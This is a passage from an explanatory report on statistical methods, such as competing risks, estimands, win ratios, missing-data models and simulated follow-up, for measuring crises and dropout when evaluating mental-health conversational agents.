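For A, this falls from 0.20 in the first session to 0.04 in the second and about 0.001 in the fourth, while for B it falls only from 0.10 to 0.08. The standard model assumes a constant ratio between the groups, which is false here. A version that allowed the ratio to change would still describe only recorded crises, so A would appear much safer than B from session 2 onwards.

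### What drug researchers found in 17 trials

Drug trials have the same problem on a larger scale, because patients stop treatment, die or leave before researchers can record a side effect. The SAVVY project, a collaboration between universities and drug companies, tested how much the choice of method matters. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2021) analysed 186 types of adverse event from 17 randomised trials, 12 of them in cancer. Each company ran the same software on its own data and shared only summary results.

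The researchers used the Aalen-Johansen estimator as their benchmark and measured how far other methods departed from it. The simplest is the incidence proportion, which divides the number of patients with a recorded event by the total number in the group. Another method converts events per patient-year into a probability by assuming a constant hazard.

A companion paper of the same name by Rufibach, Stegherr and colleagues (2020) compared the two groups within each trial. The table gives the average ratio of each method's result to the Aalen-Johansen result, so 1.00 means the two agree on average.

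| Method | Risk in the group on the tested treatment | Relative risk between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence proportion | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| One minus Kaplan-Meier | 1.21 | 0.84 |
| Constant rate, ignoring competing events | 2.10 | 0.73 |
| Constant rate, allowing for competing events | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Aalen-Johansen, with death as the only competing event | 1.17 | 0.86 |

Some individual errors were much larger than the averages. The largest in both directions came from the same adverse event, which researchers had recorded in only 3 of 274 patients. The Aalen-Johansen estimate of its risk was 3.7%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was 20.8%, more than five times too high, and the incidence proportion was 1.1%, more than three times too low. Another 17 patients had died first, and 180 had had another competing event, such as stopping treatment. Kaplan-Meier treated them all as if they could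 still have had the adverse event. With only three events, the exact size of these errors is very uncertain.

Kaplan-Meier inflated the estimated risks in both groups, but more in the control groups because they had more competing events. The errors therefore didn't cancel out in the comparison, and the tested treatments looked less risky relative to the control than they did with the benchmark.

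The differences were large enough to change conclusions. Rufibach and colleagues sorted the relative risks into four categories, from "no effect" to "major", using criteria adapted from a German health technology institute. Using Kaplan-Meier changed the category for 40 of 155 adverse events, including eight that moved from "major" to "no effect". Using the incidence proportion changed it for 17 of 156.

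Such mistakes are common in published research. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals, all in patients likely to have competing events, and found a problem with how 35 of them handled those events. In a summary of the project, Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) looked at six guidelines on drug safety, including ICH E3 and the CONSORT extension on harms, and found that none mentioned competing events. They recommend the Aalen-Johansen estimator whenever competing events occur or patients have different lengths of follow-up, and free software is available for it.

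### Where the recommendation fits, and where it falls short

The SAVVY researchers count an event as competing if the patient would see it as part of the course of the illness or treatment and if it stops the recording of the adverse event. This includes death, stopping treatment early, withdrawing consent and being lost to follow-up, if the reason may be related to the illness or the treatment's safety.

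By this rule, dropout competes with a voiced crisis. The rule also helps with live products, where people start using an agent on different dates. Someone who signed up last week and is still talking to the agent is censored, while someone who deleted the app has had the competing event. Dividing recorded crises by the total number of users would treat the new user as if she had completed the whole period without a crisis, a mistake the Aalen-Johansen estimator avoids.

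In a simulation where every patient has a crisis, leaves or completes all the sessions, nobody is censored before the end. Without censoring, the Aalen-Johansen estimate equals the incidence proportion (Stegherr and colleagues), which for agent A is the 24% of patients with a recorded crisis. By the SAVVY benchmark, Kaplan-Meier's 59% is about two and a half times too high, although only Kaplan-Meier ranks A as the more dangerous agent. SAVVY measured how well methods estimate the risk of a recorded event while patients remain under observation, but didn't test whether that risk is the right thing to compare when a treatment drives people away.

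The rule is also unsuitable for adverse outcomes in the patient's life, which can still happen after the patient leaves. If an evaluator treats dropout as competing with relapse, a man who stops using the agent on Monday and starts drinking again on Friday is counted as not having relapsed. Hernán and colleagues note that the international guideline ICH E9(R1), which sets out how trials should define what they estimate, treats loss to follow-up as missing data. This makes more sense for relapse, because the patient may have relapsed without the evaluator knowing.

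The SAVVY researchers mostly did not consider adverse events that occurred after patients stopped treatment, partly because many trials had stopped recording such events. Stegherr and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not patients continue it, requires longer follow-up. To measure this effect for conversational agents, evaluators would need to contact people who have left, or continue simulating them if the patients are simulated.

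### Dropout as the main outcome of a trial

Once dropout has its own curve, researchers can also make it the main result. Tarp, Bojesen and colleagues (2017) did this in *Effectiveness of Optional Videoconferencing-Based Treatment of Alcohol Use Disorders*, a randomised trial at a public alcohol clinic in Odense, Denmark. All 71 patients received the clinic's usual treatment. The researchers also gave 32 of them a laptop, and before each session these patients could choose to come to the clinic or talk to their therapist by video.

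Dropouts included patients who stopped turning up and patients who chose to leave before their therapist thought they should. Patients who completed treatment as planned did not count. After 180 days, 2 of the 32 patients with the video option had dropped out, compared with 12 of the 39 without it.

Tarp and colleagues also report how many patients were still in treatment. Subtracting both groups from the total gives the number who had completed it.

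| | Video option (32 patients) | Usual treatment only (39 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| **After 180 days** | | |
| Still in treatment | 24 | 24 |
| Dropped out | 2 | 12 |
| Completed treatment | 6 | 3 |
| **After 365 days** | | |
| Still in treatment | 14 | 7 |
| Dropped out | 8 | 17 |
| Completed treatment | 10 | 15 |

After six months, the video option seems to have prevented dropout without delaying completion. After a year, patients with the video option had still dropped out less, but a smaller share had completed treatment and many more were still in it. The published comparison of dropout over the year is statistically significant (p = .02), but it uses a test that gives more weight to early departures. A simple comparison of the dropout counts, 8 of 32 patients with the video option and 17 of 39 without it, gives a p-value of about .10.

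After a year, patients with the video option had cut their drinking by about as much as those without it, although the researchers had follow-up data for only 66% of patients and used the last known values for the rest. The trial was also half its planned size, so it could have missed a real difference. Only half of the patients with a laptop used it for treatment, and 37 of their 60 video sessions had technical problems. The trial is good evidence that a small change in how people receive treatment can affect whether they stay, but it gives no reason to assume that those who stay longer do better.

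Its dropout curve also illustrates the problem with Kaplan-Meier. Tarp and colleagues censored patients who had completed treatment, as if they might still drop out. Completion rules out dropout, so it is a competing event, and censoring it will tend to make the curve overstate the share of patients who leave early. The counts in the table don't have this problem.

Dermatologists routinely study why patients stop treatment, and they call the time a patient stays on a drug "drug survival". *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues, 2026) strongly recommends adding a separate analysis for each reason for stopping, because a single curve mixes patients whose drug failed with patients who no longer need it. Patients taking omalizumab for chronic hives most often stop because of remission, so a short "survival" can be a good result.

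In an artificial dataset that Barenbrug and colleagues constructed, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share of patients who stopped a drug because of side effects within ten years was 27%, but the estimate was 19% when they treated stopping because the drug didn't work as a competing event. They cite a rule of thumb that a competing-event analysis is worth considering when competing events affect more than 10% of patients or are at least as common as the event of interest. Most evaluations of mental-health agents would easily meet the first condition.

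### A separate state for each way of leaving

A multi-state model extends this approach by placing every patient in exactly one state at any time and estimating how often patients move between states. Analysing crisis and dropout as competing events is the simplest case, with one starting state and two states that patients can move to. For a mental-health agent, the following states would be more informative.

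| State | How a patient enters it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| In treatment, no crisis so far | Starts treatment | Any other state |
| In treatment after a crisis | Voices a first crisis and returns | Completion, leaving or suicide |
| Completed treatment | Attends the last planned session | Later relapse or recovery, if the evaluator follows up |
| Left improved | Leaves with clearly better symptom scores | Return, relapse or continued recovery |
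| Left worse | Leaves with clearly worse symptom scores | Return, crisis elsewhere, recovery or suicide |
| Left, reason and condition unknown | Leaves without usable scores or a stated reason | Any of the above |
| Suicide | Dies by suicide, in or out of treatment | Nothing |

Evaluators also need a rule for patients whose scores have barely changed. They could add a separate state for these patients or group them with patients whose condition is unknown, but they should decide before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could easily make an agent look better by moving borderline patients out of "left worse".

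Separate states would also prevent double entries like the one in the simulation by Steenstra and colleagues, where a patient apparently counted as both a dropout and a suicide. If a patient left treatment first and died a week later, the model would record both events in order.

To calculate how many patients are in each state, an evaluator starts with everyone in treatment and applies the estimated chances of moving after each session:

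share in a state after session t = sum over all states of (share there before × chance of moving from there to this state)

Staying in the same state counts as one of these moves. Aalen and Johansen designed their estimator for models of this general kind, so the method used for the two curves also works here.

Unlike an analysis of first events, the model also counts patients who leave after voicing a crisis. In the example with agents A and B, 76% of A's patients left without voicing a crisis. Most of those who did voice one left afterwards, which brings A's total dropout to 99% by the end of session 3, compared with 14% for B. An evaluator could compare how often patients leave before and after voicing a crisis. If many leave immediately afterwards, the agent may be responding badly to crises, or it may be successfully sending people to emergency care. The evaluator would need to read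 those conversations to find out which.

The different ways of leaving matter even more. Suppose agent K produces exactly the same crisis and dropout curves as agent A, but most of its patients leave because they have recovered. With invented numbers for 100 patients each, the results after session 4 might look like this:

| | Agent A | Agent K |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced a crisis at some point | 24 | 24 |
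| Left improved, no crisis | 4 | 60 |
| Left worse, no crisis | 52 | 4 |
| Left without a crisis, condition unknown | 19 | 11 |
| Suicide without a voiced crisis | 1 | 1 |

The table distinguishes these agents, which the two curves alone could not do. The difference would remain even if every patient whose condition is unknown had left improved in A's case and worse in K's. A would then have 23 patients who left improved and 52 who left worse, compared with 60 and 15 for K.

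Steenstra and colleagues already have most of what they need for such a model. They could use the psychological scores in their logs to compare a simulated patient's condition at the start of treatment and when he left. These scores are a better basis for sorting patients than the patients' own views of who was to blame, because a patient can blame himself for leaving an agent that convinced him he was beyond help.

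The main practical limit is the number of patients. With 30 per agent and seven states, some states would contain only one or two people, too few to estimate reliably how often patients move between states. Evaluators can easily run more simulated patients, but researchers in a trial with real people may have to combine states. They should still keep "left improved" and "left worse" separate if each has enough patients.

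## Combining dropout with symptoms and handling what was never observed

A multi-state model shows which states an agent's patients ended up in, but evaluators often want to compare agents on one result, such as the average depression score after four weeks. To calculate it, they have to decide how to count patients who left, and they may have no scores for those patients. They have to make that decision before handling the missing scores, because it determines which scores they need.

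### Five questions about one agent

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. ICH's guideline *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (ICH E9(R1), 2019) tells drug researchers to define the estimand before they design a trial. They have to state how they will handle "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and either change what later measurements mean or leave nothing to measure. Stopping treatment and dying are intercurrent events, but leaving the study is not, because it only stops researchers from collecting data they wanted.

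The guideline describes five strategies, which can produce very different results for an agent that drives patients away. Suppose agents P and Q each treat 100 people who start with a PHQ-9 score of 15, and nobody who stays with either agent gets worse. P is hostile, and 60 of its patients leave after the first session, when they score 16. By week 4 their scores have risen to 18, while the 40 who stayed have improved to 10. Q loses 10 patients, whose scores remain at 15, and its other 90 improve to an average of 11.

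Because the example is invented, it can include facts that no trial could observe. If something had kept P's 60 leavers in treatment, their scores would have reached 20, while Q's leavers would still have scored 15. The 40 patients who stayed with P would also have stayed with Q and finished with a score of 9.

| Strategy | What the evaluator reports | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Average score of all 100 patients at week 4, whether or not they left | 14.8 | 11.4 |
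| Hypothetical | Average score at week 4 if nobody had left | 16.0 | 11.4 |
| Composite | Share of patients who left or got worse | 60% | 10% |
| While on treatment | Average of each patient's last score in treatment | 13.6 | 11.4 |
| Principal stratum | Average score of patients who would stay with either agent | 10.0 | 9.0 |

All five strategies favour Q, but the gap in scores ranges from 1 to 4.6 points. An evaluator who compared only the patients who stayed would get 10 for P and 11 for Q, and prefer the hostile agent.

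The treatment policy strategy is the most useful for deciding whether to release an agent, because it covers everyone who starts using the agent. It therefore requires scores from people who have left. *MELODY trial*, the protocol for a study that includes digital therapy for insomnia, specifies using depression scores from week 12 whatever intercurrent events occur. Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2025), in *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, consider this strategy the natural choice for internet programmes, since users decide how much to do. But the result also includes the effect of any help people find elsewhere. If many of the people who left P then saw a good human therapist, P's average would improve.

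Researchers can adopt the hypothetical strategy without realising it. Heinrich and colleagues describe a trial that collects weekly depression scores only while people use a programme, then estimates the missing final scores from those weekly ones. This estimates what would happen if some "magical" measure kept everyone in treatment. For P, the estimate would depend heavily on the 40 patients who improved, so it could be far below the true 16. ICH considers the effect "if everyone had continued" poorly defined unless researchers explain what would have made people continue. It adds that being unable to tolerate a treatment may be evidence that the treatment would not have worked.

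Evaluations that count crises during sessions follow the while-on-treatment strategy, usually without anyone having chosen it. In the simulation by Steenstra and colleagues, the harmful agent's count of one self-harm crisis is correct as a measure of what happened during treatment. ICH recommends reporting the timing of departures with any such result. Heinrich and colleagues also point out that this strategy misses a hospital admission or suicide just after someone stops treatment, even though an ineffective treatment may have caused it.

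The principal stratum strategy compares the agents fairly, but only for patients who would tolerate both. Nobody can identify these patients, because each patient in a trial gets only one agent. The strategy also excludes the patients whom P drove away. The harmful agent lost all 30 of its patients, so in a comparison that includes it, there might be no patients who would tolerate both agents.

The guideline does not discuss competing events, so, as the SAVVY researchers note, it is unclear which strategy a competing-event analysis follows.

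### Counting dropout as failure

With the composite strategy, evaluators need no data from after a patient leaves, because leaving is part of the outcome. The failure rate is 60% for P and 10% for Q. These rates are hard to interpret because they combine very different events.

Heinrich and colleagues give the example of two programmes that each have a failure rate of 15%. In the first, 95% of the failures are people whose suicidal thoughts did not lessen, and 5% are people who went into hospital because of them. In the second, the proportions are reversed, which is much more worrying despite the equal failure rate.

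A composite outcome can also hide a measure on which the treatment does worse. *Utilizing Win Ratio Approaches and Two-Stage Enrichment Designs for Small-Sized Clinical Trials* (2022) gives a toy example in which a patient succeeds by responding on either of two measures. Every patient on the drug succeeds, compared with half of those on placebo. But on the second measure, nobody on the drug responds, while half of the placebo group does.

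The more patients drop out, the more dropout determines the result. *Safety-Driven Response Adaptive Randomisation* (2025) simulated cancer trials in which stopping the drug counted as if the cancer had progressed. As dropout rose, the comparison increasingly measured how well patients tolerated the drugs, and a drug that was easier to tolerate but less effective could appear better. By the same logic, a pleasant agent that helps nobody could appear better than an effective one that asks patients to do difficult exercises.

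A serious objection to counting dropout as failure is that some departures are harmless. In an earlier example, agent D helped 40 of its 100 patients recover, who then left, and it lost another 10. Counting every departure as a failure would give agent D 50 failures and agent E, which helped nobody recover, only 10.

Real data give some support to this objection. *Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adult Depression and Anxiety* reports that 38% of patients with depression and 60% of those with anxiety did not complete an online programme in routine care. Completion meant finishing more than 80% of the modules. Non-completers still improved by a moderate to large amount on average, and some may have stopped because they were satisfied. The study was observational, so some might have improved without the programme, but calling them all failures would clearly be wrong.

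One response is to grade dropouts by their reason for leaving. *Estimation of treatment effects in short‐term depression studies* lists why patients left trials of the antidepressant mirtazapine. In one trial with 88 patients, 25 left the placebo group and 17 left the mirtazapine group. These totals hide two opposite differences. More patients left the placebo group only because the treatment wasn't working (18, compared with 8 on mirtazapine), but more left the mirtazapine group only because of side effects (4, compared with none on placebo).

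ICH recommends planning to collect patients' reasons for leaving, because an entry such as "loss to follow-up" may mean that a patient gave up on a treatment that wasn't helping. For patients who give no reason, evaluators could grade departures by whether symptoms had been improving, as the multi-state model does. Under that rule, agent D's 40 recovered patients would count as successes.

The other reply is to publish each component next to the composite. Readers would then see that most of the patients counted as failures for agent D had recovered, though this wouldn't fix a badly designed composite.

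### Ranking patients from best to worst

Evaluators can rank outcomes so that a suicide counts as a worse failure than a missed appointment. The simplest way is to score patients with a terrible outcome below everyone else. *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019) does this in a heart trial by treating death as the worst possible change on a symptom questionnaire. Including the deaths barely changed the estimated effect, so the improvement in symptoms was not simply a result of fewer deaths.

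Such "worst-rank" scores work less well when the bad outcome is common. If evaluators gave every dropout the worst rank, P's median patient would have the worst possible score, and the symptoms of the 40 who stayed would not affect the median.

Statisticians introduced a more flexible method, the win ratio, in 2012. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (2025) describes how researchers compare every patient in one group with every patient in the other, starting with the most serious outcome. If one patient in a pair did better on that outcome, their group gets a win. If the two patients tie, the researchers compare them on the next outcome.

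For a mental-health agent, the order might be:

1. suicide
2. a recorded crisis
3. dropout while getting worse
4. any other dropout
5. change in symptoms

Suppose an evaluator compares four of Q's patients with four of P's. Nobody died, so every pair ties on suicide. The table shows the result for Q's patient in each pair.

| | P1: left while getting worse | P2: left while getting worse | P3: left for a new job, symptoms unchanged | P4: stayed, improved by 7 points |
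|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q1: voiced a crisis, stayed, improved by 3 points** | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| **Q2: left after moving abroad, symptoms unchanged** | Win | Win | Tie | Loss |
| **Q3: stayed, improved by 5 points** | Win | Win | Win | Loss |
| **Q4: stayed, improved by 9 points** | Win | Win | Win | Win |

Q has nine wins and six losses, so its win ratio is 9 / 6 = 1.5.

Desirability-of-outcome ranking, a related method developed for antibiotic trials, ranks all patients together from best to worst overall outcome. The result is the probability that a random patient from one group did better than a random patient from the other, with ties counting as half. With the same ranking, Q's probability is (9 + 0.5) / 16, or 59%, where 50% would mean no difference. Unlike the win ratio, this figure includes ties.

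The example also shows that ranking alone does not account for unrecorded crises. Q1 loses to P1 and P2 because Q1 voiced a crisis, but P1 and P2 left before they could voice one. If Q3 had also voiced a crisis, Q would have six wins and nine losses, and its win ratio would fall to 0.67. The hostile agent would then look better, for the same reason it does in a simple crisis count.

Evaluators could prevent this by ranking a recorded crisis and dropping out while getting worse equally. Q's win ratio would then be 11 / 4, or 2.75, and it would still be 2 if Q3 had a crisis. Clinicians may object that a suicidal crisis is worse than quitting, which is true if the evaluator knows that the person who quit had no crisis. Contacting patients after they leave would resolve that uncertainty better than any ranking.

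*Making censored pairs count* (2026) explains that the usual win ratio may not correspond to any fixed quantity in the population, because researchers observe different pairs for different lengths of time. Following all patients for the same period, including those who drop out, would remove that difference.

### Three assumptions about missing scores

Even after choosing an estimand, evaluators may lack some of the scores they need. Their options depend on why the scores are missing. Blozis (2023), in *Bayesian pattern-mixture models for dropout and intermittently missing data*, sets out the standard assumptions. In simplified notation, Y_o is a patient's recorded scores, Y_m is the missing ones, and R indicates which scores were recorded.

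- **Missing completely at random:** P(R | Y_o, Y_m) = P(R). Whether a score is missing has nothing to do with how the patient is doing, as when a server fails and deletes a day's questionnaires.
- **Missing at random:** P(R | Y_o, Y_m) = P(R | Y_o). Patients with worse recorded scores may be more likely to leave, but among patients with the same recorded scores, leaving doesn't depend on the scores nobody saw.
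- **Missing not at random:** P(R | Y_o, Y_m) still depends on Y_m. Of two patients with identical records, the one who is secretly getting worse is more likely to leave.

The name of the second assumption is misleading, since it allows dropout to depend strongly on how ill a patient was known to be.

Most trials use mixed models, which fit a typical course of symptoms for each group and let individual patients differ from it. If scores are missing at random, researchers can fit the model to every score they have without modeling why others are missing, because the probability of the data splits into one part for the scores and another for whether they are missing. In effect, the model predicts a missing score from the patient's earlier scores and from the course of similar patients who stayed.

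A harmful agent can easily break this assumption. Suppose P's patients fill in the PHQ-9 only before each session. All 100 have a recorded score of 15, and then P insults them. The 60 who leave never fill in another questionnaire, so up to that point their records are identical to those of the 40 who stayed. A mixed model would predict a final score of 10 for everyone, although the true average is 14.8.

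A questionnaire at the end of the session would have recorded the rise from 15 to 16 in those who left. The model could then have predicted a worse outcome for them, but it would still have had no data on their later rise to 18.

### What happened to people who stopped answering

Researchers occasionally reach some of the missing patients later and can check their assumptions about them. In *Wish You Were Here*, Karin, Dear and colleagues (2018) combined three trials of online therapy with 820 patients. After treatment, 138 patients did not complete the questionnaire, but the researchers reached 55 of them at the three-month follow-up.

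The missing patients had started out more depressed than those who answered every survey, with an average PHQ-9 score of 13.9 compared with 11.9. More than a third of them had also opened only one of the course's five lessons, compared with 1.5% of those who answered every survey.

Karin and colleagues then estimated the 55 patients' scores with several statistical methods and compared the results with their actual answers. Depending on the method, the estimates ranged from 32% too low to 70% too high. Methods that accounted for lessons completed and symptoms at the start were less than 8% off.

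A replication, *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, also found that people who completed little of the course were far more likely to be missing and improved less. Low adherence reduced improvement by up to 29% for anxiety, 41% for depression and 52% for general distress.

These results are encouraging because evaluators of chatbots can nearly always record how much each person used the agent. But the 55 patients may have been doing better than the 83 whom nobody reached. The number of lessons completed is also a good guide only if people who leave early tend to have similar results. One person may leave a chatbot after a single session because it solved his problem and another because it humiliated her, and their usage records would be identical.

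### Linking symptoms to the chance of leaving

If evaluators suspect that scores are missing not at random, they can model symptoms and dropout together. A joint model has one equation for each. In the standard form described in *Modelling variable dropout in randomised controlled trials with longitudinal outcomes*, adapted here to two agents, the equations are:

y_i(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂g_i t + u_i + v_i t + e_i(t)

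h_i(t) = h₀(t) × exp(αg_i + γ(u_i + v_i t))

The first equation describes the symptom score of patient i at time t. The average patient starts at β₀ and changes by β₁ per week, or by β₁ + β₂ with agent P (g_i = 1). Each patient also has two random effects, u_i for how much worse than average the patient was at the start and v_i for how much faster than average the patient is deteriorating. The last term, e_i(t), is random fluctuation.

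The second equation gives his hazard of leaving. It depends on a baseline hazard, h₀(t), on the agent, and on the same random effects, which link the two equations. If γ is 0, patients who are worse than expected are no more likely to leave than others with the same agent. If γ is 0.2, a patient who is 5 points worse than expected has about 2.7 times the hazard (e^(0.2 × 5)).

The model can therefore estimate that people who left were probably getting worse, and it adjusts the average course of symptoms accordingly. *Effectiveness of a community-based rehabilitation programme following hip fracture* used joint models in a trial of rehabilitation at home. Patients who coped better with everyday tasks were less likely to drop out (estimated γ = −0.3). The researchers allowed for this link and found no significant difference between the groups in everyday functioning, anxiety or depression.

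A joint model suits chatbot evaluations in one respect, because people can use chatbots at any hour. *Association between surgery with anesthesia and cognitive decline in older adults* explains that models with shared random effects can handle irregular assessment times, while the main alternatives are hard to apply without regular ones. Evaluators who use simulated patients could also add a random effect for each persona if they run personas more than once, as Steenstra and colleagues did with some of theirs. *Analysis of Cohort Stepped Wedge Cluster‐Randomized Trials With Nonignorable Dropout* gives equations for a similar model, in which patients are grouped by clinic or other cluster.

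However, the standard model treats every departure alike. If half of the patients who leave an agent have recovered and the other half are deteriorating, the two patterns can cancel out and leave γ near 0. The evaluator might then wrongly conclude that dropout was unrelated to symptoms. Giving each reason for leaving its own hazard and its own γ would avoid this, if the reasons are known.

The model also assumes that a patient's scores and dropout time are independent given the random effects. *Handling informative dropout in longitudinal analysis of health-related quality of life* states this assumption explicitly. It is reasonable for someone who deteriorates steadily over several weeks. But if a stable patient leaves because of one cruel message, neither u_i nor v_i captures the sudden change, and the model will predict that he stays as he was.

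### Selection models, pattern-mixture models and weighting

Blozis compares joint models of this kind with two older approaches, which divide the probability of the scores and the dropout pattern differently:

Selection model: f(Y, R) = f(Y) × f(R | Y)

Pattern-mixture model: f(Y, R) = f(R) × f(Y | R)

In a selection model, researchers describe the scores all patients would have if none were missing, then how the chance of leaving depends on those scores. For instance:

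log-odds of leaving = a + b × last recorded score + c × next score, which is missing if the patient leaves

If c is 0, scores are missing at random. Researchers can't observe c directly because they never see the next score of anyone who left. They can still estimate it by assuming that the scores follow a particular shape, such as a bell curve. If the recorded scores lack the upper half of the curve, the model assigns the missing patients to that half. But real depression scores are often lopsided, and the method may wrongly attribute that shape to dropout.

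In a pattern-mixture model, researchers divide patients by when they left and let the course of symptoms differ between groups. Blozis applies this approach to a schizophrenia drug trial with 437 patients, in which 35% of the placebo group and 19% of the drug groups had no score at week six. The records fall into nine patterns, from complete data to a single score at the start. All four main assessments were available for 59% of patients on placebo, compared with 75% of those on a drug.

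For agent P, a simple pattern-mixture calculation would be:

average final score = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (10 + δ)

The first part covers the 40 patients who stayed. In the second, δ is how much worse the leavers are than the stayers at week 4. Its true value is 8, which gives the correct average of 14.8, but the evaluator has no week-4 scores from leavers and has to choose a value. This makes the assumption easy to see and argue about, an advantage over a selection model. Blozis found that nearly all of about 200 published applications nevertheless used only one model, with a single variable for whether or how far patients had completed the study.

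Evaluators can also leave the missing scores blank and give more weight to remaining patients who resemble those who left. In inverse-probability weighting, each remaining patient's weight is one divided by the probability that a similar patient would still be in the study.

In the earlier example, 20 of Agent C's 50 vulnerable patients attended the second session, so each counts as 2.5 people. Of the other 50, 47.5 attended, so each counts as about 1.05. The unweighted crisis rate had fallen to 0.16 per session, but the weighted rate is 0.20, the same as if nobody had left.

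Weighting works here because the evaluator knows which patients are vulnerable. If patients leave for reasons nobody recorded, the weights will be wrong. The weights also become unstable as patients drop out. By the fourth session, only about three of C's vulnerable patients remain, and each must represent nearly 16 people. Weighting would be impossible for Steenstra and colleagues' harmful agent because no patients remained to represent the others.

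### How wrong the assumptions would have to be

Researchers cannot determine from the recorded data alone how patients fared after the records stopped, but they can test how much their conclusion depends on their assumptions about that period.

In a tipping-point analysis, the evaluator makes the assumption about people who left gradually less favourable until the conclusion changes. Suppose leavers are δ points worse than stayers with both agents. P's average is then 10 + 0.6δ and Q's is 11 + 0.1δ, so P looks better until δ reaches 2, after which Q does. The evaluator only needs to judge whether people who left a hostile agent are likely to be more than 2 points worse than those who stayed.

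The trial by Tong and colleagues lost 38 chatbot users and 13 waitlist participants. Among those who answered the final questionnaire, the average depression score was 6.85 in the chatbot group and 7.14 in the waitlist group, a difference far from statistically significant.

Assuming the missing waitlist participants resembled the rest of their group, the two groups would have equal averages if the missing chatbot users averaged about 7.9. This is quite plausible, as the participants who dropped out had started at 9.57 on average. But for the chatbot group to be 2 points worse than the waitlist group, its missing members would have to average about 15.3, which would mean moderately severe depression. The missing data could easily hide a lack of benefit, but an average harm of that size would require those who left to have worsened dramatically. A few very bad outcomes could still remain hidden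 because they would barely change the average.

Worst-case bounds replace assumptions about typical leavers with the most extreme scores possible. On the PHQ-9, these are 0 and 27.

| Missing chatbot users | Missing waitlist participants | Chatbot average | Waitlist average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All score 27 | All score 0 | 12.3 | 6.5 | Chatbot 5.8 points worse |
| All score 0 | All score 27 | 5.0 | 8.9 | Chatbot 3.9 points better |

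The true difference between the participants' averages must lie in this range, whatever happened to those who left. But the range is so wide that the chatbot could be anything from very effective to very harmful. The range narrows only if researchers collect more scores.

Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, are narrower because they rest on an additional assumption and answer a smaller question. Here the assumption is that anyone who would answer the final questionnaire after using the chatbot would also answer it after being on the waitlist. The calculation has three steps:

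1. In the chatbot group 72.9% answered, compared with 91.0% on the waitlist. About 20% of the waitlist answers, (91.0 − 72.9) / 91.0, must therefore come from people who would not have answered if they had been given the chatbot.
2. Nobody knows which answers these are, so the researcher removes the highest 20% of waitlist scores and then, separately, the lowest 20%. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve with the published spread, the average of the rest is about 5.3 in the first case and 9.0 in the second.
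3. Compared with the chatbot users' 6.85, the chatbot is somewhere between 1.6 points worse and 2.1 points better.

Depression scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, so someone with the original data would get slightly different bounds. The assumption may also fail, for example if some people would drop out because they tired of waiting but would stay if given the chatbot. More importantly, Lee bounds apply only to people who would answer in either group. This excludes anyone the chatbot caused to leave, so evaluators should not use the bounds alone to judge whether an agent is safe.

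Researchers can also calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would need to be to explain away a result. *Estimation and Inference of the Win Ratio for Two Hierarchical Endpoints* (2026) does this for a heart trial, comparing patients on death and then on a chest-pain questionnaire that many had not completed. The factor would need to be associated with both completing the questionnaire and the outcome by a risk ratio of at least 1.98. Readers can then judge whether such a factor is likely. If a conversational agent is hostile, users' anger at it might well be strong enough.

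### Scores that do not exist

All these methods assume that a missing patient has a score someone could have recorded. A patient who died by suicide after the second week has no depression score to record in the fourth week. ICH therefore advises against treating measurements after death as missing.

Unless researchers handle deaths separately, a mixed model treats a patient who died like one who forgot to fill in the questionnaire, and its estimated trend in effect includes a recovery score for the dead patient. Steenstra and colleagues used linear mixed models for their recovery scores, and 13 simulated patients in the five conditions they compared died during the four weeks.

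The treatment policy strategy cannot handle deaths, because symptoms cannot be measured afterward. Evaluators can rank death as the worst result in a composite outcome, or report the number of deaths next to the survivors' average score. The average alone would be misleading, because an agent whose most depressed patients died could appear to have improved mood.

Leaving deaths out entirely is worse. Heinrich and colleagues argue that when someone dies by suicide immediately after being assigned to a group, researchers may exclude that person only if they are certain the assignment had nothing to do with the death. The person may have despaired at being given a treatment that seemed useless, in which case excluding the death would discard evidence against that treatment.

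### Following simulated patients after they leave

In a simulation, evaluators can keep simulating patients after they quit, which produces the data that a trial would lack. Steenstra and colleagues ran 369 patient-weeks and would have needed at most 351 more to do this. Patients who had quit would have no more sessions but would still complete the recovery questionnaire every week, providing the scores that the treatment policy strategy requires.

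Evaluators could also address the hypothetical strategy by rerunning the simulation without the option to leave. They would have to give the simulated patient a reason to keep attending, such as a court order or a family member's insistence, and the choice of reason could change the results.

Rerunning the simulation from the first session would produce a different course of treatment, so it would be better to copy it at the moment the patient quits and continue it twice, once with him out of treatment and once with him back in it. Steenstra and colleagues' software saves its progress in checkpoint files, which could make this easier. Evaluators would still need several continuations per patient, because a single one might be unusual.

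They could estimate which personas would stay regardless of which agent they got by running each persona many times with both agents. For example, a persona might stay with P in 3 of 20 runs and with Q in 18 of 20. No trial can do this, because a real patient can start treatment for the first time only once.

The complete data would also make it possible to test statistical methods against known answers:

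1. Simulate every patient to the planned end, including those who leave.
2. Delete everything that a trial would not have recorded, such as inner states and all scores after a patient left.
3. Apply each method to what remains.
4. Compare its estimate with the complete data for the estimand it is meant to address.

For agent P, a mixed model based on questionnaires before each session would give 10. The evaluator would see that this is 4.8 points too low for the treatment policy estimand and 6 points too low for the hypothetical one.

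The second step is important because the logs of simulated patients contain the states, such as hopelessness, that lead the patients to quit. A method that relied on those recorded states could perform very well in simulation and then fail with real people, whose hopelessness nobody records after every message.

The correct answers would also depend on how the simulation portrays patients after they leave treatment. A language model might make most of them feel relieved or most of them relapse, depending on its instructions. Evaluators should therefore test each method under several versions of the simulation, including one in which patients leave for a reason that can't be inferred from the retained data. A method that fails in a plausible version is unsafe to rely on, but evaluators would need data from real people who left to choose the version closest to reality.
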